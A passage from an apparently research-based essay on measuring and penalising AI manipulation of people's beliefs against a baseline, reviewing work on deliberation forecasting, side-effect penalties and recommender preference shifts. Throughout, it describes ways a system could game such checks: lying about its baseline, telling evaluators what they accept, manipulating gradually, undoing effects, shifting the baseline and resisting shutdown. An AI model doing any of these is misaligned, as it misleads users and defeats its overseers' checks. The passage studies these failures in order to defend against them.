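$$0.25\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

This is about 0.245 for a correlation of 0.20, and 0.20 for a correlation of 0.59. Reducing the error to 0.025, the size of the gap in the patient's case, would require a correlation of 0.995. A superhuman predictor might come much closer to that correlation than present twins, which mostly run on weaker models than the ones Vivalt tested. But people's own answers vary from week to week for reasons that no survey or interview records, and close verdicts may depend on that variation.

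A tester also needs to know how a message would change a particular person, and differences between people's reactions are harder for models to predict than average reactions. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

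People can differ greatly in how much a persuasive conversation changes their beliefs. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after each message from a persuasive chatbot. They sorted 84 of the conversations into two clusters. Beliefs moved by an average of 0.04 in one cluster and 0.44 in the other, where most of the movement came early and some was later reversed. The overall average is about 0.23, which would be a bad forecast for almost anybody in either cluster.

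Moore and colleagues also compared ways of simulating a listener. A language model rated how human the belief changes looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing a listener scored about 65. A simulator that kept an explicit record of the listener's related beliefs, and updated them after each message, scored 81. This suggests that a predictor's structure matters as well as its general ability, though producing belief changes that look human is easier than correctly forecasting those of a specific person.

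The most useful data for such forecasts may be each person's own reactions to earlier messages. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins given a person's past ratings of messages predicted their new ratings better than the other methods did, though noise in the human ratings limited all the methods. Unfortunately, a company that has such data on its users could also use it to influence them.

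### Predicting deliberation

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to forecast the judgements people reach after careful thought. If each of these takes five hours, collecting a million of them is impractical. But people's quick judgements are easy to collect and often agree with their careful ones, so an algorithm might learn to predict careful judgements from many quick ones and a few careful ones.

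Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a quantity was above or below some figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute, then again during the following three minutes. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true. They had up to eight minutes in all and could search the web. The algorithms then had to predict the final probabilities.

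The results were weak. Always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.137 for the political statements and 0.138 for the quantities, and the best algorithm reduced these only to 0.123 and 0.098. When the researchers hid the slow judgements for 97% of the training examples, the best errors were 0.127 and 0.112. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement remained, so the quick judgements were a fairly good substitute for the slow ones.

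Evans and colleagues blamed their dataset. People changed their minds less than expected between the quick and slow judgements, and the differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn much from the wording. The best algorithm for the quantities used neither the wording nor the identity of the person answering.

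In one of their comparisons, a model had the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence. Its error for the political statements was 0.242, much higher than the error from always predicting 50%. This helps in choosing between targets because it shows that a predictor can know the truth perfectly and still predict poorly what people conclude after a few minutes of research.

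The research organisation Ought, which took part in the project, has since discontinued the web app that collected the judgements. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the project as a step towards a larger plan called distillation and amplification. Amplification gives a person more help thinking through a question, and distillation trains a fast system to predict the judgements the person reaches with that help. The hope was that repeating the two steps would produce systems that predict better and better judgements.

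Researchers can now use language models to simulate the deliberation itself, and two studies from September 2026 compared such simulations with real deliberative polls. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 voters read balanced briefings and discussed them. The voters' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab then gave the briefings to simulated versions of the voters. Hostility fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, hardly changed with DeepSeek V3, and rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1.

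The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the simulated voters read the briefings but didn't meet anyone from the other party. A further experiment provides stronger evidence. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These articles give no reason to think better of one's political opponents, so much of the change in these simulations must have come from something other than the information.

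In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had simulated citizens talk to one another in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then reran the discussions without letting participants see what the others said. With five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place on average, so seeing one another's arguments had little effect on the average result.

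On most questions, the simulated groups also ended close together whether they started all in favour, all against, or evenly split. This agreement probably reflects the model's own leanings rather than a single conclusion that reflection leads to. The groups tended to finish on the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen before any discussion, and real people's opinions usually lay elsewhere. Jang and colleagues based simulations on the records of 498 people surveyed for a Korean poll about two nuclear reactors, but the simulated citizens reproduced neither the panel's opening views nor its later changes of opinion.

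Jang and colleagues used recent models, including a version of GPT-6, but switched off step-by-step reasoning. Wali and Tayyab used older models. Better models may well do better, which anyone could test with another poll. Longer reflection is harder to forecast. Suppose a patient's conclusion depends on which of many questions they look into next, and a predictor gets each choice right 95% of the time. It will get ten choices in a row right only about 60% of the time. Some of the mistakes won't matter, because different routes can lead to the same conclusion, but the tester can't tell how often that happens without watching real people take those routes.

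### When the speaker supplies the baseline

If these forecasting problems were solved as far as the data allow, the best predictor of the patient's beliefs might be the assistant talking to the patient, since choosing a persuasive message requires the same ability. The assistant would then be a natural source for the baseline as well, but a very small lie could corrupt the test. Its message fails because the deliberated belief is 0.60, below the halfway point of 0.625. If the assistant reported 0.63 instead, the message would pass, and no experiment on one patient could expose an exaggeration of 0.03.

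Unintentional errors cause trouble too, if the assistant uses its own forecasts to choose among messages. Suppose 100 possible messages would all leave the patient equally far from the target, and each forecast of that distance has a typical error of 0.05. If the assistant sends the message with the best forecast, that message will on average appear to leave the patient about 0.125 closer to the target than it really does, because the assistant has selected for a lucky error. Forecasts from a second predictor with independent errors would not show this advantage on average. If the second predictor's errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the assistant's, perhaps because both learned from the same data, its forecasts would still show an advantage of about 0.10.

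The baseline estimate should therefore come from someone who doesn't control the speaker, preferably using a system trained on different data. The tester should record the estimate before seeing the message and keep it from the speaker. Even then, the evidence about the patient may not be independent of the assistant. If the assistant has advised the patient for years, it has already influenced the patient's messages, their survey answers, and what they would think if it stopped advising them today.

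Tarsney suggests building separate "defensive systems" that assess what other AI systems write and add missing context. Developers could train them to move people's beliefs towards the conclusions other people reached after sustained inquiry. This would be expensive, but Tarsney notes that it might be needed only once per generation of AI. If the law required such systems, he would want strong assurance that their training was politically neutral, for example because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population.

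### Getting the predictor to report what it knows

An independent predictor may still not report its best forecast, a problem AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a predictor to answer questions about what patients would believe, and rewards answers that human evaluators judge correct. The predictor can earn the reward by reporting its own forecast or by giving the answer it expects the evaluators to accept. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the evaluators can discover the truth, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. They differ on questions the evaluators can't check, which are the ones the tester most needs help with.

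For example, the developer might have records of what many patients concluded after a week of research. The predictor's internal calculations imply that this patient would settle at 0.60 after a week but drop to 0.45 after a month, once the patient realised who would have to look after the children. The evaluators have never seen what patients conclude after a month of reflection and expect the extra time to change little, so a predictor that has learned to give answers they approve of will also give 0.60 for the month.

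Greater skill doesn't solve this, since a better predictor of patients is likely to be a better predictor of evaluators too. The problem is much less serious when the baseline is silence. If a predictor regularly misreports what people would have believed without a message, its forecasts will differ from the control group's beliefs, and the tester can detect this without understanding how the predictor works. To prevent the predictor from reporting accurately only when it expects a check, the tester can choose the control group after the predictor has made its forecasts.

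### Asking whether a day's research would change your mind

Users could also ask the AI about the baseline. Tarsney discusses a 2021 proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues, whose main standard for AI systems was to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. If a system meets this standard, a user who suspects subtler manipulation can ask it whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind, or whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading.

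This makes the speaker state a claim about the baseline, so a misleading speaker has to admit the problem or say something false. The claims can also be spot-checked. Suppose an assistant tells thousands of users that they have a 5% chance of changing their minds if they do the research. A tester could pick 200 of them at random and pay them to do it. If 40 change their minds instead of the expected 10, the assistant's answers are badly wrong.

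Tarsney finds the idea useful but doubts that it is a reliable safeguard. People who see an advert or a political message often have no chance to ask it anything. A capable AI could discourage the right questions, for instance by winning more trust than it deserves, or could answer them misleadingly without an outright falsehood. And an unwary user may simply not think of asking. (He notes that Evans and colleagues don't claim otherwise.)

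Like a change test against full information, the question also counts the patient's earlier mistakes against the assistant. To find out whether the assistant misled them, the patient would have to ask whether the belief they would reach through research is further from their present belief or from the one they would have held without the conversation. The research must also be independent of the assistant, because a patient who spends the day asking it more questions or reading pages it wrote does little to check its answers.

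### Which arguments may enter

A simulation of someone's reflection needs a rule for which arguments the person will encounter. This rule matters more with a superhuman predictor, because it can invent arguments of its own. Suppose the patient would settle at 0.60 after considering what people have written about the operation. If the simulation also includes the most persuasive case for surgery that the predictor can construct, the patient settles at 0.80. If it includes the most persuasive case against surgery instead, the patient settles at 0.35. The assistant's message passes the direction test if the target is 0.80, but fails if the target is 0.60 or 0.35.

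Excluding manipulative arguments would be circular, because the tester is running the simulation to find out what counts as manipulative. Tarsney's restriction to publicly available information excludes arguments the predictor has just invented, but a company could make them eligible by publishing them. The tester could prevent this by admitting only information that was public before a certain date, but would then miss recent discoveries, such as a side effect that doctors found last month.

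Another option is to let the predictor argue both sides as well as it can. This is fairer than letting it argue one side, but equal effort doesn't guarantee a fair result. The dangers of an operation may be easier to describe vividly than eight more years of dull pain. The tester could require that each argument hold up against a reply, or that the patient be told the source of each argument, and each rule would produce a somewhat different target. A more accurate simulation wouldn't show which rules to use, but people can debate them openly and choose them before a test.

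### Influence apart from the information

An earlier proposal on an AI alignment forum is meant to avoid choosing a target. The test is whether an AI's action influenced a person in any way "apart from conveying information x". The comparison uses HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), an idealised version of the person who can consult copies of themselves while answering a question. Those copies can consult further copies, and so on. A patient's HCH could ask one copy to read the trials and another to think about childcare, then combine their answers.

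The proposal compares two versions of this idealised person across a range of questions q:

$$\text{HCH}(q \mid \text{AI takes the action}) \approx \text{HCH}(x, q \mid \text{AI does nothing})$$

On the left, the AI has acted on the real person, and that person's HCH answers the question. On the right, the AI has done nothing, but the HCH reads the statement x before answering. If the answers match, the action had no important effect beyond what x conveyed. Suppose an assistant rings the patient and explains the survival rate in a warm and urgent voice. If the patient's HCH then favours the operation more than it would after reading the survival rate on a page, something other than the survival rate caused the difference.

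The proposer preferred HCH to a one-hour simulation of the patient because HCH could capture long-term preferences as well as immediate reactions, but conceded that x might itself be manipulative. The test defines manipulation only by what text can do to an idealised reader. An assistant that mentions the survival rate but omits the recovery could pass, as long as the same half-truth would affect the patient equally in writing.

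One commenter objected that an action might change the answers only slightly and yet greatly change what happens when somebody acts on them. The proposer responded by including questions about whether the person approves of the AI's policy. Another commenter asked where x comes from. If the AI may choose any x, it could threaten the patient with a gun and then defend itself by finding some argument that would have produced the same state of mind. The tester would have to require that x be a reasonable equivalent of what the AI actually did, which again calls for a judgement about which kinds of influence are alike.

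A commenter also objected that if the AI can work out what HCH would answer, people might as well ask it what HCH would tell them to do. The proposer hoped that the comparison would be easier than working out the answer. An AI might be able to tell that a phone call changes the patient's HCH only through the survival rate, even if it can't calculate what that HCH would decide about the operation. Similarly, a doctor can be confident that two brands of a drug will have the same effect on a patient without knowing what the effect will be.

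The reply was that a well-calibrated estimate is enough and reliable calculation shouldn't be required. When a calibrated predictor gives a probability of 70%, it is right 70% of the time, however little it knows. This is much more realistic, since nobody can calculate the answer of an endless tree of consultations. The proposer agreed that "estimate" was the better word but also wanted considerable precision. In the patient's case, a forecast of the deliberated belief with a typical error of 0.10 can be perfectly calibrated and still give only a 60% probability that the message deserves its flag. With a typical error of 0.01, the probability is 99%.

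Testers can check the predictor's calibration only where they can observe what people conclude. For example, they could give people ten human helpers and a week, then see how often the predictor's forecasts of those people's conclusions come true. They would still have to assume that the predictor stays calibrated for a thousand helpers and a year.

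## Training a system against a baseline

A developer who can forecast a baseline can also build it into training, so that a system loses reward when it moves people away from the baseline. Proposals of this kind usually have the form

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times D(\text{after},\ \text{baseline})$$

The task reward measures what the developer wants the system to achieve, such as bookings or correct answers, and the weight λ sets the penalty for each unit of distance. Abdulhai and colleagues used a similar penalty when they trained a model on belief misalignment.

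A test with a threshold either flags a message or passes it, whereas a penalty only lowers the reward for messages far from the baseline. A system will still learn to send those messages if the task reward is high enough. Flaws in the comparison also matter more in training than in testing, because a system in training tries many messages and learns to repeat the ones that score well. It may well find the rare manipulative messages that the comparison misses.

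Suppose a hospital rewards an assistant according to the patient's final credence, b, that an operation is worth having, because convinced patients book more often. The baseline is the belief the patient would reach after ideal deliberation, 0.60. With squared distance, the total reward is

$$b - \lambda(b - 0.60)^2$$

which is highest at b = 0.60 + 1/(2λ). With a weight of 2, the assistant learns to bring patients to 0.85, the same result as the one-sided message in the earlier examples. A weight of 10 reduces this to 0.65, but no finite weight removes the push completely.

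With absolute distance, any weight above 1 keeps patients at 0.60, and any weight below 1 sends them to complete certainty. Lowering the weight from 1.1 to 0.9 would take the system from not pushing patients at all to pushing them as hard as possible. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn about such jumps. Developers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the system does something useful, and a single reduction can turn a system that does nothing into an unsafe one.

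### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers trying to stop AI agents from doing needless damage have already studied how the choice of baseline affects training. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. An agent penalised for distance from the starting state took the dish off the belt under two of the three distance measures. If it had left the dish alone, the customer would have eaten the sushi and the agent would have been penalised for a change it did not cause.

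An assistant could learn to block changes in the same way. For example, worsening pain would raise the patient's credence from 0.40 in March to 0.60 by June. An assistant penalised for distance from the March belief would lose reward as the credence rose. It could avoid the loss by playing down the pain or discouraging the patient from seeing a surgeon.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the agent never acts. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats the dish with or without the agent. In another gridworld, though, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent was penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact.

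A system penalized for departing from a baseline may undo its own effects after earning its reward, which researchers call offsetting. For example, an assistant might earn its reward when a patient correctly answers that recovery takes two months. Without the assistant, the patient would still expect a weekend in bed, so the assistant can then reduce its penalty by persuading the patient that a weekend is enough. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. The patient may already have arranged two months of leave and childcare.

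Some offsetting is useful. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and should close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Similarly, an assistant that calms a frightened patient by calling an operation routine should later explain the risks. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system should be free to undo what it did on the way to its goal, but not the consequences of reaching the goal. Distinguishing the two requires a causal model of the task. Another proposal is to keep rewarding the system for as long as the task stays done, but Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the system a reason to resist being switched off.

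The third baseline resets at every step, comparing the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. This baseline avoided both failures in the gridworlds and is still used, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

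In a conversation, however, this means that everything the assistant has already done becomes part of the baseline. If it takes the patient from 0.40 to 0.85 in n equal steps, the squared distances add up to

$$n \times \left(\frac{0.45}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{0.2025}{n}$$

so ten small pushes cost a tenth as much as one large one, and the system can learn to mislead people gradually. Honest corrections also become expensive. An assistant that has misled a patient by mistake has paid for the error already, and it pays again to correct it, because the correction moves the patient away from what they would believe if it now said nothing.

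The third baseline can miss delayed effects too. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Similarly, an assistant could recommend an enthusiasts' forum that the patient won't read until next week. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing more, both with and without its latest action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that jumps in such a simulation can't then prepare to land. An assistant that plans to describe a risk and then put it in proportion would be penalized for all the alarm the first message would cause if the second never came. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating what the agent would really do next.

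Even an accurate score for every message may not show an assistant's effect over a year. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) studies interventions on AI agents, such as reviewing an agent's requests to cancel customers' orders. It finds that the effects of single reviews do not generally add up to the effect of a policy of reviewing every request. To learn the effect of a year with the assistant, a developer has to compare it with a year without one.

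Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against that crash would not deter the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an assistant that falls silent halfway through explaining how to stop taking a blood thinner may leave the patient in danger, and almost anything it says will look good by comparison. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default instead. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to use an agent that always hands decisions to a human. For the hospital, the default might be a nurse who answers every question.

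### When better forecasts make the penalty worse

Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem that gets worse as the system gets better at forecasting. In many environments, small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Suppose an assistant tells a patient which car park to use. A weak predictor would forecast no effect on the patient's decision about surgery. A much better one might predict that the patient will arrive early and sit beside someone who is recovering badly, and that the probability of the patient choosing surgery will therefore drop from 0.40 to 0.15.

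If even a remark about parking has a large penalty, the system will learn to say nothing. The developer can lower the penalty's weight until it no longer deters ordinary remarks, but then it also won't deter manipulation that changes beliefs by a similar amount. Making the system a worse forecaster would not solve this, because it needs good forecasts to avoid doing harm.

One remedy, which Lindner and colleagues credit to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. The parking advice leaves the chance of consent almost unchanged when averaged over everyone the patient might sit beside, while a one-sided account of the operation raises it whoever is in the waiting room. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty based on this idea. With a superhuman predictor, the developer would also have to decide which events count as chance, because the predictor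 might be able to predict who will be in the waiting room.

A penalty on the size of a change can also lead a system to choose the wrong means. In another of their examples, an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Suppose an honest explanation of the operation would shift six of the patient's beliefs by 0.20 each, a total of 1.20, while a lie about the recovery would shift one belief by 0.80. If either would secure the patient's consent, the assistant gets a smaller penalty by lying. A penalty based on the direction test would avoid this, but, as usual, it would need a target for each belief.

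### A recommender with a penalty

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested such a penalty on simulated users. A recommender system chooses the items in people's feeds, and it can increase engagement by showing them what they like or by changing what they like.

Ideally, the researchers would have compared each user's preferences with those of someone who could access and absorb all the content, a kind of full-information baseline. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they instead used a recommender that picks items at random, which at least removes the influence of the system's own choices. They call the changes in users' preferences under this recommender "natural preference shifts".

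The simulated users all began with similar preferences. At each step they chose an item from a selection, favouring items they liked, and their preferences then drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

They trained recommenders to maximise either immediate or long-term engagement, with and without a penalty. The reward for the penalised versions gave equal weight to how well the chosen items suited the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had after natural shifts. Apart from scale, this is the same as subtracting a third of the distance from each of the two baselines. The table shows total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

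| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Immediate, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After natural shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement because it drove users into one region. The items they ended up choosing scored −0.08 by their initial preferences. The penalty raised that score to 6.21 and the score under natural shifts from −1.09 to 4.57, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of about 30% slight, but a company might disagree.

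The researchers trained the penalised recommenders on the same scores they used to judge them. The improvement therefore shows that the training worked, but not that users ended up with better preferences. Plots offer some further support, since users' preferences stayed closer to their starting point and to the natural shifts under the penalised long-term recommender.

These recommenders also learned from the true rules of the simulation, and no company has such rules for real people. In a second test, the researchers trained a model of the users on their past choices and then trained recommenders against this model. Under the true rules, the penalised long-term recommender still scored 5.61 for initial preferences and 4.43 for natural shifts. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised version's score for natural shifts at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. The model still ranked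 the two recommenders correctly, but a developer who only checked whether the score was positive would have approved the manipulative one.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing people's preferences, and that real people are more complicated than simulated ones. A random feed is also only as neutral as the collection it draws from. If most of the available videos promote a fad diet, users shown a random feed will drift towards the diet, and that drift will count as "natural".

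### Removing the reward for influence

A developer can stop a system from gaining reward by changing people, instead of penalizing it for the change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to "delicate states", which are parts of the world, such as someone's political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The system calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate state had followed its "natural distribution", meaning the values it would probably have taken under some default action.

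In an example from an online discussion of this approach, a website suggests five posts one at a time, and the reader leaves at the first one they don't open. They open a post about cats half the time. They open a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but opening it makes them so fond of pandas that they open every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2.0, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the system instead calculates clicks as though the reader's tastes stayed the same, the total for pandas is only 0.66, so it shows cats.

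Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the natural distribution: simulate a default policy the designer trusts, use a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume the state doesn't change. They tried all three in a simulated recommender, with a random recommender as the default policy. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and simulating the default policy did best, by a small margin.

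Some drift remained, and even a random recommender caused it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to influence people is therefore not enough to prevent drift if ordinary behaviour changes them anyway. If the articles that most interest someone also radicalise them, a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show those articles. The method also gives an assistant no credit for teaching if the developer treats all the patient's beliefs as delicate.

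### Eight objectives for people who change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider whether a better objective could solve the problem. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially values this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values each further dose at +100. From the third dose, a system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment comes out ahead by converting him. The researchers compare eight objectives:

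| Objective | How it judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Gives even more freedom to manipulate, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
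| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate result only | Permits quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
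| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still move people away from it |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | The system must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. The privileged reward is the closest to ideal deliberation. Its second weakness, which is easy to overlook, is that a system trained to give people what they would want on reflection may change what they want in the process. A similar change occurs in another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it, so a system that serves his ambition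 turns him into someone who no longer shares it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the last objective in the table would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They consider some influence unavoidable and propose limits on it. One limit caps both the total departure from a reference policy and the change in any single step. Another requires that people not regret the outcome, judged by their preferences at the end. A successfully manipulated person may have no regrets, so this requirement has the same flaw as final reward, and the caps have to prevent the manipulation. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and a developer would still have to choose the size of each cap.

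### Moving the baseline

A system can also reduce its penalty by bringing the baseline closer to what it wants people to believe. It can do this with earlier messages that change what people infer from silence. In a previous example, a patient expected the assistant to mention any real risk, so when no answer came, their credence in a serious risk fell from 0.30 to 0.04. An assistant could spend weeks building that expectation. If it then falsely said there was no risk and left the patient at 0.04, the lie would have no measured effect, because silence would have had the same result.

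Farquhar and colleagues require that the estimate of the natural state not depend on anything the current action affects. This rule stops a message from changing the baseline it is measured against, but earlier messages can still change that baseline.

A system that becomes everyone's usual source can move the baseline for a whole population. Suppose patients would be at 0.40 if they never met the assistant's claims, and at 0.85 if they met them anywhere. If a share p of the patients who don't use the assistant hear its claims from relatives, websites or doctors who do, the average belief without the assistant is 0.40 + 0.45p, and the measured effect of using it is

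$$0.45(1 - p)$$

When p reaches 0.90, the effect is only 0.045, though the assistant misleads its users just as much as before. A control group won't reveal this, because its members have heard the claims too.

People can sometimes protect themselves by using a system less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who opposes a policy and sees only articles in favour of it. If they click on everything, their opinion moves towards the articles, but they can prevent this by gradually cutting back. This protects them much less once their friends repeat the same claims. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the single-user work on changing preferences to populations, where such effects would appear.

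The developer could freeze the baseline by recording forecasts before releasing the system. But frozen forecasts go out of date, and the system would be penalized for changes caused by real news, as it is when the baseline is the starting state. The developer could instead withhold the system from a few regions, which gives a more current comparison as long as the system's claims don't reach them.

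### Harmful paths back to the baseline

A penalty based only on the final belief ignores earlier changes in belief. Suppose an assistant frightens a patient on Monday, raising their credence from 0.40 to 0.85. The patient signs the consent form on Tuesday, and by Friday the assistant has calmed them back down to 0.40. If the patient would have stayed at 0.40 all week had the assistant said nothing, a penalty based on Friday's belief is zero.

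Scoring every message doesn't necessarily help. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that charges the agent for the change in its distance from the baseline at each step. If d is the distance and T the last step, then, ignoring a discount for later steps, the charges add up to

$$(d_1 - d_0) + (d_2 - d_1) + \dots + (d_T - d_{T-1}) = d_T - d_0$$

All the intermediate distances cancel. The assistant pays 0.45 for frightening the patient and gets 0.45 back for calming them down.

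Adding up the distances themselves would catch the detour, as would the constrained objective of Carroll and colleagues, which applies to the whole course of a person's preferences. But a strict limit on every intermediate belief could also rule out good teaching, such as presenting the best case for a mistaken theory before refuting it. A developer could instead measure beliefs whenever the listener makes a decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing a form or sending money.

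### Signs of trouble

Most of these failures would leave traces that a developer could look for after training:

| Failure | Possible sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outside changes | When real news breaks, users change their minds less than non-users | Compare with what users would believe now without the system |
| Undoing useful effects | Users know less a week after the system collects its reward | Test users again at a time the system can't predict |
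| Misleading people gradually | Many small shifts in the same direction | Cap the total change as well as each step, as Kanwal and Tran propose |
| Delayed effects | Beliefs keep moving after the conversation, especially among users who follow the system's links | Simulate or survey what happens later |
| Excessive caution | The system says less as its forecasts improve | Compare probabilities, as Lindner and colleagues suggest |
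| Moving the baseline | Non-users come to believe what the system tells its users | Keep old forecasts and some regions without the system |
| Harmful detours | People make decisions when their beliefs are furthest from the baseline | Record beliefs at each important decision |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, non-users may come to agree with a system because it is right, and users may forget a lesson on their own. Lindner and colleagues suggest asking a human whether the change is acceptable when the penalty is large, instead of simply deducting the penalty from the reward. They also recommend running systems on historical data and deliberately extreme cases before release.

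The developer should keep at least some of these checks out of training. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training on DeliberationBench, and their warning also applies to every sign in the table. If the system lost reward whenever users forgot a lesson within a week, it might learn to wait eight days before undoing the lesson.
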